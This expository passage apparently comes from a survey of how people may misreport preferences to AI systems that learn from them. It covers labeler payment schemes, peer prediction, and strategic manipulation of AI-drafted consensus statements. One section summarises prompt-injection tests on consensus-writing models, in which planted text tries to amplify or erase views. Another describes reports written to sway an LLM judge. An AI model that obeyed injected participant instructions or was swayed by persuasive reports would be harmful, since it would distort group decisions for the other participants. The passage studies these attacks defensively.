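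Suppose you like A best, B next and C least, while one colleague demonstrates B and the other demonstrates C. If you demonstrate A, there is a three-way tie, which gives you an average utility of 1/3. If you demonstrate B, B wins. No other combination of your colleagues' choices gives you a reason to lie. The table shows your total utility for two sets of values.

| Your values for A, B and C | β | Demonstrate A (honest) | Demonstrate B |
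| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

At β = 0, lying can benefit you if your second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible sets of values. At β = 1, lying can benefit you only if twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your first choice plus 1/3, which is true of one ninth. By the same geometry, the share for any β is 1/(3 + 6β). It falls to 1/63 at β = 10 but never reaches zero, because some people will always be nearly indifferent between their top two options. These shares count the sets of values for which a lie could help in some situation, so lies would actually help less often.

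### Honest actions can hide a compromise

Even when everyone acts honestly, a robot that sees only people's favourites can miss a good compromise, just as a random dictatorship can. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but is neither person's favourite.

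The proposed solution is to have people reveal a full ranking. The robot lets each person choose repeatedly but carries out each option only once per person. Impatient people will choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An option scores 1 point for each person who chooses it first, 1/2 for each who chooses it second and 1/3 for each who chooses it third. The robot then picks an option, half the time completely at random and half the time with probability proportional to its score.

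With M options, the best possible welfare is provably at most √(M log M) times what this method achieves, up to a constant factor, however many people take part. In the example with two people, though, the method's average total is 0.66, slightly less than the 0.67 from choosing entirely at random. The ranking does not show that both people nearly agree on the middle option.

### When everyday actions carry enough weight

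Most robots and assistants are useful because they keep working long after people teach them, which makes β small. If the three colleagues demonstrate for one day and the assistant then works for 250, β is 1/250, far below the 1/3 needed for honesty. A larger group helps because each person has less influence. With a thousand colleagues, one extra call moves the assistant by only a thousandth of a call a day, or a quarter of a call over the 250 days, which is too little to make the extra call worthwhile.

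A robot can also discourage lying by counting only each person's most frequent choice as their vote. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a vote of this kind, in which each person acts many times and the robot then acts once. To cast a false vote, someone has to act against their own wishes at least half the time. If each false choice lowers a person's payoff by at least 0.1 and the robot's action is worth at most 1 to them, honesty is a dominant strategy once everyone acts more than 20 times. But if the robot acts 250 times, by the same calculation each person has to act more than 5,000 times.

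Markets show that people may accept losses to mislead a system that learns from their choices. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study a seller who sets prices by observing what one buyer accepts. Suppose an advertising space is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and the seller asks 8. Buying it a hundred times at that price gains the buyer 200 dollars. If the buyer refuses the first ten offers and the seller then lowers the price to 4 for the other ninety, the buyer gains 540. With each refusal, the buyer gives up a worthwhile purchase in order to misrepresent what the space is worth to them. The paper cites evidence that advertisers have behaved strategically in real auctions for search advertising.

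Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer is as patient as the seller, any pricing method will lose revenue in proportion to the number of rounds. The seller can do better against an impatient buyer, who gains less by lying. For example, a buyer who cares only about the first twelve rounds gains 24 dollars by accepting every offer and only 12 by refusing the first ten. Lying also becomes less profitable if the seller spends more of the time learning, because the buyer then has to refuse more good offers. Real stakes therefore work best when people care mostly about the present, which is unlikely if they are training an assistant they expect to use for years.

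### People who can't act on what they want

The objective assumes that the same reward function applies to a person's own actions and to the robot's, but many people's choices at work depend on what their employer demands. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways an employer is watching*, describes a pharmacist who treated patients with chronic conditions and often needed interpreters. Managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. An AI system that learned from those records could infer that she preferred short appointments. Higher stakes would make the error worse because she would have even more reason to obey.

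Unequal wealth distorts payments, and it also affects what people are able to demonstrate. In the phone example, a manager with time to spare might have a β of 0.1, while an hourly worker who has to collect a child from school might have a β of 1. The manager can make three extra calls to influence the assistant but the worker can't, so the worker behaves honestly and the manager gets the assistant they want.

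People may also want something different for everyone than they choose for themselves. A driver who often speeds may still want self-driving cars to obey the limit. Watching that driver does not reveal this preference, however much the driver risks by speeding.

### People who know they are watched

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would not have learned racist remarks from people's work accounts, because people would have faced worse consequences for posting them there. That is plausible, but people also face consequences for posting honest opinions that their boss dislikes, so a system trained on work accounts would learn what people are willing to say in front of their employers.

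Meta began recording its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in 2026 to train AI agents to do office work, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. The company said it would not use the data for performance reviews. It was planning to cut a tenth of its workforce, and its chief technology officer had announced that agents would eventually do most of the work.

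Meta wanted to learn skills rather than preferences, but the incentives are similar. Employees who work badly on purpose lose time and may get into trouble, so their demonstrations have real consequences. But they may prefer an agent that has learned badly if a capable one might replace them. The second term of the objective then rewards poor teaching, and the lost time and risk of trouble may not be enough to prevent it.

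An employee can also withhold demonstrations, which is easier than falsifying them. After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). If people pause it during their most sensitive or difficult work, the remaining record is accurate but unrepresentative. In June, Meta was preparing to suspend the programme over security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*).

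### Later work with several people

Recent research on assistants that affect several people has mostly left strategic behaviour aside. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) examine what happens to a bystander when an assistant learns to help only one user. They generated 400 small grids with boxes the assistant could move, and measured how much the bystander's actions affected where things ended up, compared with when the assistant acted at random.

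The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the assistant's powers and objective. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. An assistant that gave equal weight to both people's influence often avoided the harm, but it earned the user significantly less reward. The simulated people never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, but a real bystander who was repeatedly blocked might start to act as if they needed the space more than they did.

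In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on requests from several simulated users. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed instructions with 94.2 per cent accuracy when the users agreed and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. Some users falsely claimed permission to see confidential data, but the test did not measure whether users could gain by misstating their preferences, because the correct response depended on fixed rules about each user's authority. The researchers warn that a model without a clear rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever writes most assertively. Users who noticed this would have a reason to sound more insistent than they felt, and an insistent message takes almost no effort, unlike three extra phone calls.

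## How can careful, honest ratings be rewarded when no one knows the right answer?

The people in the earlier sections misreported their preferences because they cared about the outcome, but many paid labelers don't care which answer wins. For a labeler comparing two long answers to a medical question, reading both takes five minutes, while clicking on one takes two seconds. Neither strategyproof rules nor VCG payments give that labeler a reason to read the answers.

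Pay can also tempt people to give whatever answer earns more. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied on screening questions to get better-paid work. Some claimed to own devices they didn't have. A developer has to give labelers a reason to be careful and honest, usually without knowing which rating is right.

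### Checks and bonuses

The simplest method is to hide a few questions whose answers the developer already knows, called golden questions, and pay a bonus to labelers who get them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific. Each person chose the safer chatbot response in each of nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The golden questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw an added line on each telling them which response to select.

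| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions that looked like the rest separated careful from careless labelers somewhat better, but even then the two groups differed by less than one question in seven. Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that bonuses make people more careful. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, warns that large bonuses may not improve people's work.

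Labelers who know they will probably pass the test can also reduce their effort until they are only just safe from failing. Adding golden questions therefore improves the test much more slowly than it would if effort were fixed. Liu and colleagues proved that, with this behavior, the chance of failing someone who works as hard as the developer wants shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 reduces that chance by a little more than half.

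A golden question also needs an answer that almost everyone accepts. Questions on which people's preferences differ have no such answer, so a developer can't use this method where it most needs careful ratings. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests asking labelers to judge a random selection of pairs twice and checking whether their two judgments match. This check requires no correct answer, but a labeler can pass it by always picking the longer response.

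### Why paying for agreement fails

A developer with no answer key can compare raters with each other. Suppose two raters read the same pair of responses, each correctly identifies the better one with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the developer pays each rater 1 when they agree, careful raters earn an average of 0.68 per pair, but raters who both always choose the first response earn 1 without reading anything.

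Paying raters for agreement can also discourage honesty when everyone else is honest. Suppose the raters instead mark single responses as safe or unsafe, again with 80 per cent accuracy, and nine in ten responses are safe. A rater who notices a problem should conclude that there is only a 31 per cent chance that the response is unsafe, and a 38 per cent chance that the other rater will mark it unsafe. The rater is therefore more likely to agree with the other by marking the response safe.

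Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports, in a way that removes this temptation. In the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the developer turns each report into a forecast of the other rater's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. Here, a report of "unsafe" would become a forecast that the other rater will say "unsafe" with probability 0.38, and "safe" would become a forecast of 0.22. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, a rater who expects the other to be honest does best by reporting honestly, because the honest report produces the forecast that matches their own belief.

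To calculate these forecasts, the developer has to know how common unsafe responses are and how accurate the raters are, and the raters have to share those beliefs. Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, points out that equilibria with uninformative reports can pay at least as well. In this example, honest raters earn 0.81 on average, while raters who all mark everything safe earn 0.95.

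### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Later schemes use several tasks to measure how often raters would agree without reading anything. The developer pays 1 if two raters agree on a pair they both judged, and deducts 1 if the first rater's answer on that pair matches the second rater's answer on a different pair. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) call this a bonus-penalty payment in *Carrot and Stick*. The table assumes that the better response and the longer one are each equally likely to come first or second.

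| What both raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement across pairs | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read carefully and answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always choose the first response | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Read carefully and choose the worse response | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Choose the longer response | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the deduction, a rater who notices an unsafe response also scores better by reporting it. Raters mark only 26 per cent of responses unsafe, so an honest report of "unsafe" earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 on average. Saying "safe" instead earns 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12, because raters say "safe" so often that the deduction is larger. The developer doesn't have to know any of these percentages in advance.

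For this to work, the tasks must be similar but unrelated, the raters' errors must be independent, and raters must not be able to tell which pairs will be used for the bonus and which for the deduction. Even then, raters who all reverse their answers earn as much as honest ones. No payment based only on reports can prevent this unless the designer knows something about which answers to expect. But reversing answers takes as much work as reporting them honestly, and raters have no obvious reason to do it.

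The last row shows a more serious problem. Raters who all choose the longer response earn almost three times as much as honest raters, and they only have to glance at the screen. The usual guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that raters learn nothing about a pair except which response seems better to them. Raters who all paste their pairs into the same chatbot could earn the higher payment too.

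A developer could try to break this habit by having an expert judge some of the pairs, but the expert may have to judge most of them. Suppose the expert is always right and length has nothing to do with quality. A rater who reads carefully then earns 0.30 when compared with the expert and nothing when compared with a colleague who goes by length. A rater who goes by length earns nothing against the expert and 0.50 against the colleague. Careful reading therefore earns more only if the expert judges more than five eighths of the pairs. If the developer instead paid only for the pairs the expert had judged, careful reading would earn more however few those were, but each payment might have to be large to cover the work on all the other pairs.

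### Comparisons and rankings

Comparisons of the same few responses are related, so someone who knows that A beats B and B beats C can guess how A will do against C. Chen and colleagues use this connection to pay three raters who each judge a different pair. The first compares A with B, the second C with B, and the third C with A. A first rater who chooses A earns 1 if the second rater also rejects B, and loses 1 if the third rater rejects A.

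Suppose all quality rankings of the three responses are equally likely and each rater is right 80 per cent of the time. If the first rater thinks A is better than B, the second rater will choose C over B with probability 0.56, and the third will choose C over A with probability 0.44. The first rater therefore earns 0.12 on average by choosing A and loses 0.12 on average by choosing B.

Honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which they all reverse every answer. The proof assumes that the responses seem equally promising before anyone reads them, so it doesn't hold if labelers know that C comes from a much better model. When the researchers tested their payments on real data, including people's sushi preferences, honest reports still had an advantage even though the data didn't fit all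 the assumptions. But raters who go by length would again do better, averaging 0.33.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to labelers who rank several responses. A labeler gains a point for each pair that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair that the peer puts in the opposite order. This scheme pays only for agreement, which failed when most responses were safe. It works better for rankings because neither order of a pair is more likely before anyone reads the responses. A labeler who thinks A is better than B therefore has reason to expect others to think so too.

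If the other labelers are honest, honesty gives a labeler the highest average score and at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. This matters to labelers who need a minimum score to keep getting work, because a higher average alone might not help them reach it.

Labelers could still agree to submit the same ranking every time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each labeler, so that "the first one" can refer to different responses for different people. They prove that, if labelers can't coordinate on how the responses are numbered, they earn the most when everyone ranks honestly, tied only with everyone reversing their honest ranking. Shuffling alone doesn't hide which response is longer, so labelers could still coordinate on length. Rephrasing might hide it, but it also changes the wording, and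 developers often want to know which wording people prefer.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

Labelers decide how carefully to read before they decide whether to be honest about what they saw. With the bonus-penalty payment, a rater whose accuracy is q, paired with one whose accuracy is p, earns

2 × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

on average. Suppose a quick skim gives an accuracy of 0.7 instead of 0.8. If the other rater reads carefully, careful reading earns 0.18 and skimming earns 0.12. If the other rater skims, the amounts are 0.12 and 0.08. Careful reading is therefore worth an extra 0.06 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

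If the time saved by skimming is worth 0.05 to each rater, there are two equilibria, one where both raters read carefully and one where both skim. When both skim, neither gains by switching to careful reading alone. The developer can remove this second equilibrium by doubling the payments, because careful reading then earns at least 0.08 more than skimming, whatever the other rater does. But the developer has to know roughly how much the raters' time is worth to them.

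Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a model of RLHF in which labelers choose both their effort and whether to be truthful. It makes the same assumptions about comparisons as reward modelling does. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have:

- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility* suggests, by its name, that labelers should not be able to settle into answering without reading.
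- *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* adapts the requirement that honesty be a best response when others are honest.
- *Effort Competitiveness* concerns the effort that labelers put in.

They also propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They "hope to prove" that it has all three properties, so for now it is a research plan.

Evidence on how people respond to peer-based payments is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people could do extra tasks to learn more before making a prediction. One group had no incentive for accuracy, one placed bets that depended on other people's answers, and one placed bets that depended on the true outcome. Effort differed significantly across the three groups and was highest in the group whose bets depended on the true outcome. In another experiment, a similar peer-based payment had no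 effect on honesty. Neither experiment involved people comparing chatbot responses.

Rewarding effort can also be unfair. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that such rewards may disadvantage people who have little time or are unfamiliar with the task, even if they try just as hard as others.

### Labelers who know they are in the minority

The schemes above assume that one response really is better and that labelers see this imperfectly, but often labelers want different things. Suppose 70 per cent of labelers like brief answers and 30 per cent like detailed ones, and everyone knows this. Under the bonus-penalty payment, someone who likes detail earns 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 by choosing the detailed answer and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 by choosing the brief one. The payment therefore rewards even a careful labeler for hiding their preference, and the developer would conclude that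 everybody likes brief answers.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, works better for people with minority opinions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and they also earn more for accurate predictions.

This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose nobody knows exactly how many people prefer detail to brevity. People who like detail expect 40 per cent of others to like it too, while people who like brevity expect only 20 per cent of others to like detail. Someone who likes detail therefore expects the average prediction to be about 28 per cent (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20) and the true figure to be higher, at 40 per cent. Someone who likes brevity expects 80 per cent of others to agree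 with them and the average prediction to be 76 per cent. Each expects their honest answer to be surprisingly common, though only one of them can be right.

If everyone already knows the split, no answer is surprising, and the payment for surprising answers encourages neither honesty nor lying. The method also doubles the number of questions each labeler has to answer. It is easiest to use when many people judge the same pair, but collecting those extra judgments would make training data much more expensive.

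### Paying with influence instead of money

A platform can also reward accurate people by giving their later reports more weight. Hao and Duan study this for services such as the navigation app Waze, where users judge which of two AI-written explanations of the traffic is correct. Each user reports a probability, and the platform uses a weighted average of these reports to train its model. Everyone starts with the same weight. After each round, the platform checks what happened and adjusts each person's weight according to their accuracy.

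Whether this encourages honesty depends on how the platform measures accuracy. One suitable measure is the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 if there is congestion and 0 if there isn't. A driver who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, but 0.30 if they exaggerate to 1. An honest report therefore gives them the best chance of keeping their influence.

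Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the platform's total shortfall from the best it could have done with hindsight. They prove that their method keeps workers honest and that its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This remains true if only one worker reports in each round.

They also prove that two common alternatives can keep making errors at the same rate forever. One estimates each worker's reliability from the workers' own answers, without checking those answers against the truth. The other is the median rule, which is strategyproof but never gives more weight to workers who have been accurate. If an accurate driver reports 0.9 and two careless ones report 0.5 and 0.4, the median is 0.5, however many times the first driver has been right before.

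The method requires the platform to learn the correct answer eventually, though that answer may contain limited errors. In California, a platform could use delayed data from nearly 40,000 traffic sensors under the roads. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack this kind of verification. For example, no measurement can establish which of two poems is better. If the platform treated the majority's opinion as the truth, it would give the most influence to people who guess what the majority will say.

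Influence is also a poor reward for labelers who don't care about the model, unless higher weights bring higher pay. It appeals most to people who want to steer the result, and they might build it up to use on a question that matters to them. A driver could report accurately for months and then falsely report congestion on their own street to keep other cars away. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that Hao and Duan, in earlier work (2024), assumed that labelers want to influence the estimated reward function rather than the finished model's behaviour.

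### Free-text reports

A written comment can explain what is wrong with a response, which a click can't do. Two honest people will rarely write the same sentence, but a language model can measure how closely their comments are related. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have a model predict one answer with and without seeing a second, and reward the second according to how much it improves the prediction. They use the method to evaluate and train language models, so the answers come from AI systems rather than paid labelers.

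The same idea could apply to labelers' comments. For example, before seeing the first labeler's comment, the model might give the second labeler's exact words a probability of one in a million. If the first comment says that the recommended dose is too high, and the second labeler noticed this too, the probability might rise to five in a million. The first labeler could be paid the natural logarithm of this fivefold increase, about 1.6. If the first comment said only "good answer", the probability would hardly change and the payment would be close to zero. Like the deduction for agreement across pairs, this rule gives almost no reward for remarks that fit any response. But labelers could still coordinate by commenting on something easy to see, such as the number of paragraphs.

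Using a language model as the judge also allows manipulation, because the person being paid can write to persuade it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) examines this problem for paid advisers. Suppose a company asks several contractors for written plans to move its computer systems. The same language model could read the plans, choose a contractor, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payment. Della Penna argued in 2024 that such an arrangement can work under strong conditions, including a very accurate model. The new paper shows what goes wrong if a contractor's plan also influences the later judgement of success. A plan that describes every likely failure as a normal stage of the work may win the contract and also make the model more likely to judge the work a success.

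Della Penna proves that honest advice remains best if

γ > D + 2 × L × ε.

Here γ is how much more an adviser would earn from honesty than from the best lie if their report had no effect on the judge. D is how much they could gain directly from the company's decision. L is the most a judgement can change their payment, and ε is the most their report can change the probability of a judgement. If a judgement can change the payment by 100 dollars and the report can change the judgement's probability by 5 percentage points, the last term is 10 dollars. An adviser whose γ is only 8 dollars may therefore do better by lying, even if they gain nothing directly from the choice of contractor.

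Raising the payments doesn't solve this. If the company multiplies them by ten, honesty earns 80 dollars more, but the possible gain from influencing the judge rises to 100 dollars. Higher payments can outweigh only D, because D stays the same.

Adding more advisers doesn't encourage careful reports if payments depend only on a shared record that the model compiles from everyone's reports. When many people have similar information, the record will be almost the same whatever any one of them writes, so each has almost nothing to gain from being careful. Della Penna proposes letting every report influence the decision but judging each adviser only on evidence from other sources, such as test results, later audits or other advisers' reports.

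A company that can't afford outside evidence for every case can use it for a random share of them. If it does so for half, ε falls from 5 to 2.5 percentage points and the last term falls from 10 dollars to 5, so the 8-dollar reward for honesty is enough as long as D is below 3 dollars. The company has to choose these cases after it receives the reports, or advisers will write honestly only when they expect an outside check.

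## What happens to honesty when an AI writes the compromise or learns the rule?

Proofs that a mechanism is strategyproof usually start from a fixed set of possible outcomes and a rule that someone can write down. Novikov's general definition of a mechanism includes both. AI can work without either, because a language model can read what people write and draft a compromise none of them had thought of, and a learning algorithm can search for the rule.

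A mechanism is strategyproof only if each person's options depend solely on other people's reports. A model that drafts the options from everyone's comments violates this condition, because each person's comment changes their own options. Legal exploited a similar effect when it overstated the value of the balanced version to get it onto the operator's shortlist.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system for drafting compromises is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. It works in five steps:

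1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, which the people then rank themselves.
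5. The people criticise the statement that comes first, and the machine uses their criticisms to write revised statements for another vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one of the six members acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The machine's statements still won 56 per cent of the comparisons. They averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators', but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length.

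In three further sets of groups, people also preferred the statement revised after criticism to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Views within groups converged too, with the majority's lead over the minority growing by about eight percentage points on average. That lead didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results.

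The machine's only formal guarantees of fairness concern its election. Each predicted ranking counts equally, and two nearly identical drafts can't split their supporters' votes. Neither property ensures that the 16 drafts cover the range of opinion, or that the model predicts everyone's rankings equally well. The researchers found that people in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and that their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the initial statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Other systems may not do as well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 language models and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions.

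### Lying to the Habermas Machine

All of these results come from people who had little reason to lie, because no decision depended on the statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine treats opinions as sincere and that some people may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They call for red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate it.

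The machine uses rankings, which prevent people from exaggerating how strongly they like or dislike a draft. An earlier version added up predicted strengths of preference, which may reward such exaggeration. People can still gain by misreporting their order of preference. Suppose five people rank drafts A, B and C as ABC, ABC, CAB, BCA and BAC. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins. If the fifth person reports BCA instead, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The Schulze method resolves such circles by comparing chains of victories, and a chain is as strong as the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. A's direct victory over B has a strength of three, and so does the chain in which B beats C and C beats A. A and B tie, which gives the fifth person an even chance of getting B, their favourite.

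In the machine's simulated election, the fifth person would have to write an opinion that leads the reward model to predict the ranking BCA. That is harder than filling in a ballot, but an opinion also influences which drafts the machine writes. The researchers placed opinions and statements on a line from disagreement to agreement, and 96 per cent of the statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. If the machine responds to opinions roughly as an average does, someone whose ideal is 7 would again gain by writing as if it were 10.

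This is only a possibility, because patterns among sincere people don't show what one exaggerated opinion would do. The check on the range wouldn't reveal the exaggeration either, since an extreme opinion widens the range. And if critics pull the revised statement towards their own views, people who are content with the first statement may gain by criticizing it.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), an assessment of democratic processes for AI, calls the machine's robustness "not fully tested". It suggests that an extreme opinion might have more influence than others, but that rounds of criticism could offer some protection. Criticism would help if the other members noticed that a statement was skewed, but they would see only the statement and not the opinion behind it. They could also exaggerate in their criticisms.

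### Hostile instructions and false opinions

No one appears to have published a test in which people give such a system false opinions to get a statement they prefer. The closest work is a chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which tests ready-made language models against prompt injection (text a participant writes to take control of the model). The researchers took opinions from a 2023 British experiment and added text designed to amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. They checked whether the model's consensus statement still agreed with the majority.

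The attacks exposed weaknesses, but a combination of defences substantially reduced the number of statements that ended up on the wrong side. One screens the opinions for injected instructions, another converts the opinions into a structured form, and a third trains the model further. The researchers warn that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

These defences address a different problem from misreporting. A filter can look for a sentence telling the model to ignore everybody else, but a moderate who pretends to hold an extreme opinion writes nothing suspicious. Payments for informative comments don't solve this either. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) proves that sources do best by being truthful under a method that scores their factual claims, but there is no fact to check when someone says how strongly they feel about the voting age.

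An organiser could protect part of the process by dividing people at random into writers and voters. The machine would draft two statements from the writers' opinions, and the voters would choose between them by majority. Voters would then have no reason to lie, because they would be choosing between two options they did not help create. The writers could still exaggerate, and their influence over the two drafts might matter more than the final vote.

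Scaling up creates a further risk that an organised minority could win. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would combine the statements from each group of ten tables, then combine the ten results. If the larger side prevailed at every stage, 216 people could win by placing six members at each of six tables in six of the ten groups. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but if people could choose their tables, an organised minority could arrange it.

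### A slate of statements

A single compromise may leave out people who disagree with it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative called generative social choice, in which a language model writes several statements and each one represents an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The method uses a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and to write new statements for a group. It first looks for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly, measured by the support of the least enthusiastic of them. It adds this statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the process with the other 80.

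This guarantees a form of proportional representation. If 20 people all rate their assigned statements below some level, there is no other statement that all of them would rate at or above that level. However, the proof assumes that the model finds the best statement each time. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the model was not sensitive enough to the required group size, so the researchers also had it write statements for clusters and random samples of opinions. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), reports that GPT-4o had trouble identifying groups with similar opinions, so the paper's method forms the groups first and uses GPT-4o only to write a statement for each.

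Even a perfect model would leave people with a reason to lie. Suppose six people need a slate of two principles for their shared assistant, each representing three of them. The table shows how much each person values three possible principles.

| | Ask before acting | Keep answers short | Cite sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persons 1 and 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
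| Persons 5 and 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

If everyone is honest, the method first chooses "ask before acting" and sets aside persons 1, 2 and 3. It then chooses "cite sources" for the other three. If person 3 claims to value "ask before acting" at only 8, the method still chooses that principle first, but it sets aside person 4 instead of person 3, whose preferences now count in the second choice. Persons 3, 5 and 6 all value short answers at 6, so the second principle is "keep answers short".

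Person 3 now has both of the principles they like, and person 4 has lost one. The lie works because person 3 understated their support for something that would have won anyway. Both slates are proportional according to the reported preferences, so an auditor who checked only the proportionality guarantee would find nothing wrong. A person who cared only about the one statement assigned to them would have no reason to tell this lie.

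### Choosing each word fairly

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice leave the drafting to a model whose choices nobody can inspect. They instead apply fairness to each token as the statement is written. They represent each participant with a separate language model, which can be an ordinary one prompted with that person's opinion. The more likely that model is to write a text, the more they assume the participant likes it. The possible tokens at each step form a tree, and each path from start to finish is a complete statement.

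Their first method produces a lottery over statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the participants' expected utilities. This guarantees that the lottery is in the core. This means, for example, that if a third of the participants could assign a third of the probability to any statements they liked, they could not make one member of their group better off without making another worse off. In a small simulation with three possible tokens at each of four steps, the researchers confirmed that no group could improve on the Nash lottery, but groups could improve on a uniform lottery and on the single statement with the highest total utility.

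The core protects groups according to their reported preferences, which can be false. Suppose two people consider statements A, B and C. Person 1 values A at 1, C at 0.6 and B at 0, while person 2 values B at 1, C at 0.6 and A at 0. If both report honestly, the lottery always picks the compromise, C. If person 1 claims to value C at 0.45, the lottery picks A about 9 per cent of the time and C otherwise. Person 1's true utility rises from 0.60 to 0.64, while person 2's falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

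A lottery is awkward when a group needs one agreed text, so Blair and Larson's second method searches for the single statement that is best for the least satisfied person. In their tests, it served that person better than the Habermas Machine did. But this goal rewards people who appear unwilling to compromise. Suppose person 1's model gives statement A a probability of 0.6 and statement C 0.3, while person 2's gives them 0.2 and 0.4. C wins because its lower figure is 0.3 and A's is 0.2. If person 1 writes a more uncompromising opinion, their model might give A 0.8 and C only 0.1. C's lower figure is then 0.1, so A wins, although person 2 prefers C. Blair and Larson's fairness proof and tests both rely on the preferences that the models represent. They leave open whether people would write the underlying opinions honestly.

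AI delegates can now take part in such procedures too. In *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), the delegates write and rank the candidate statements.

### Learning the rule from data

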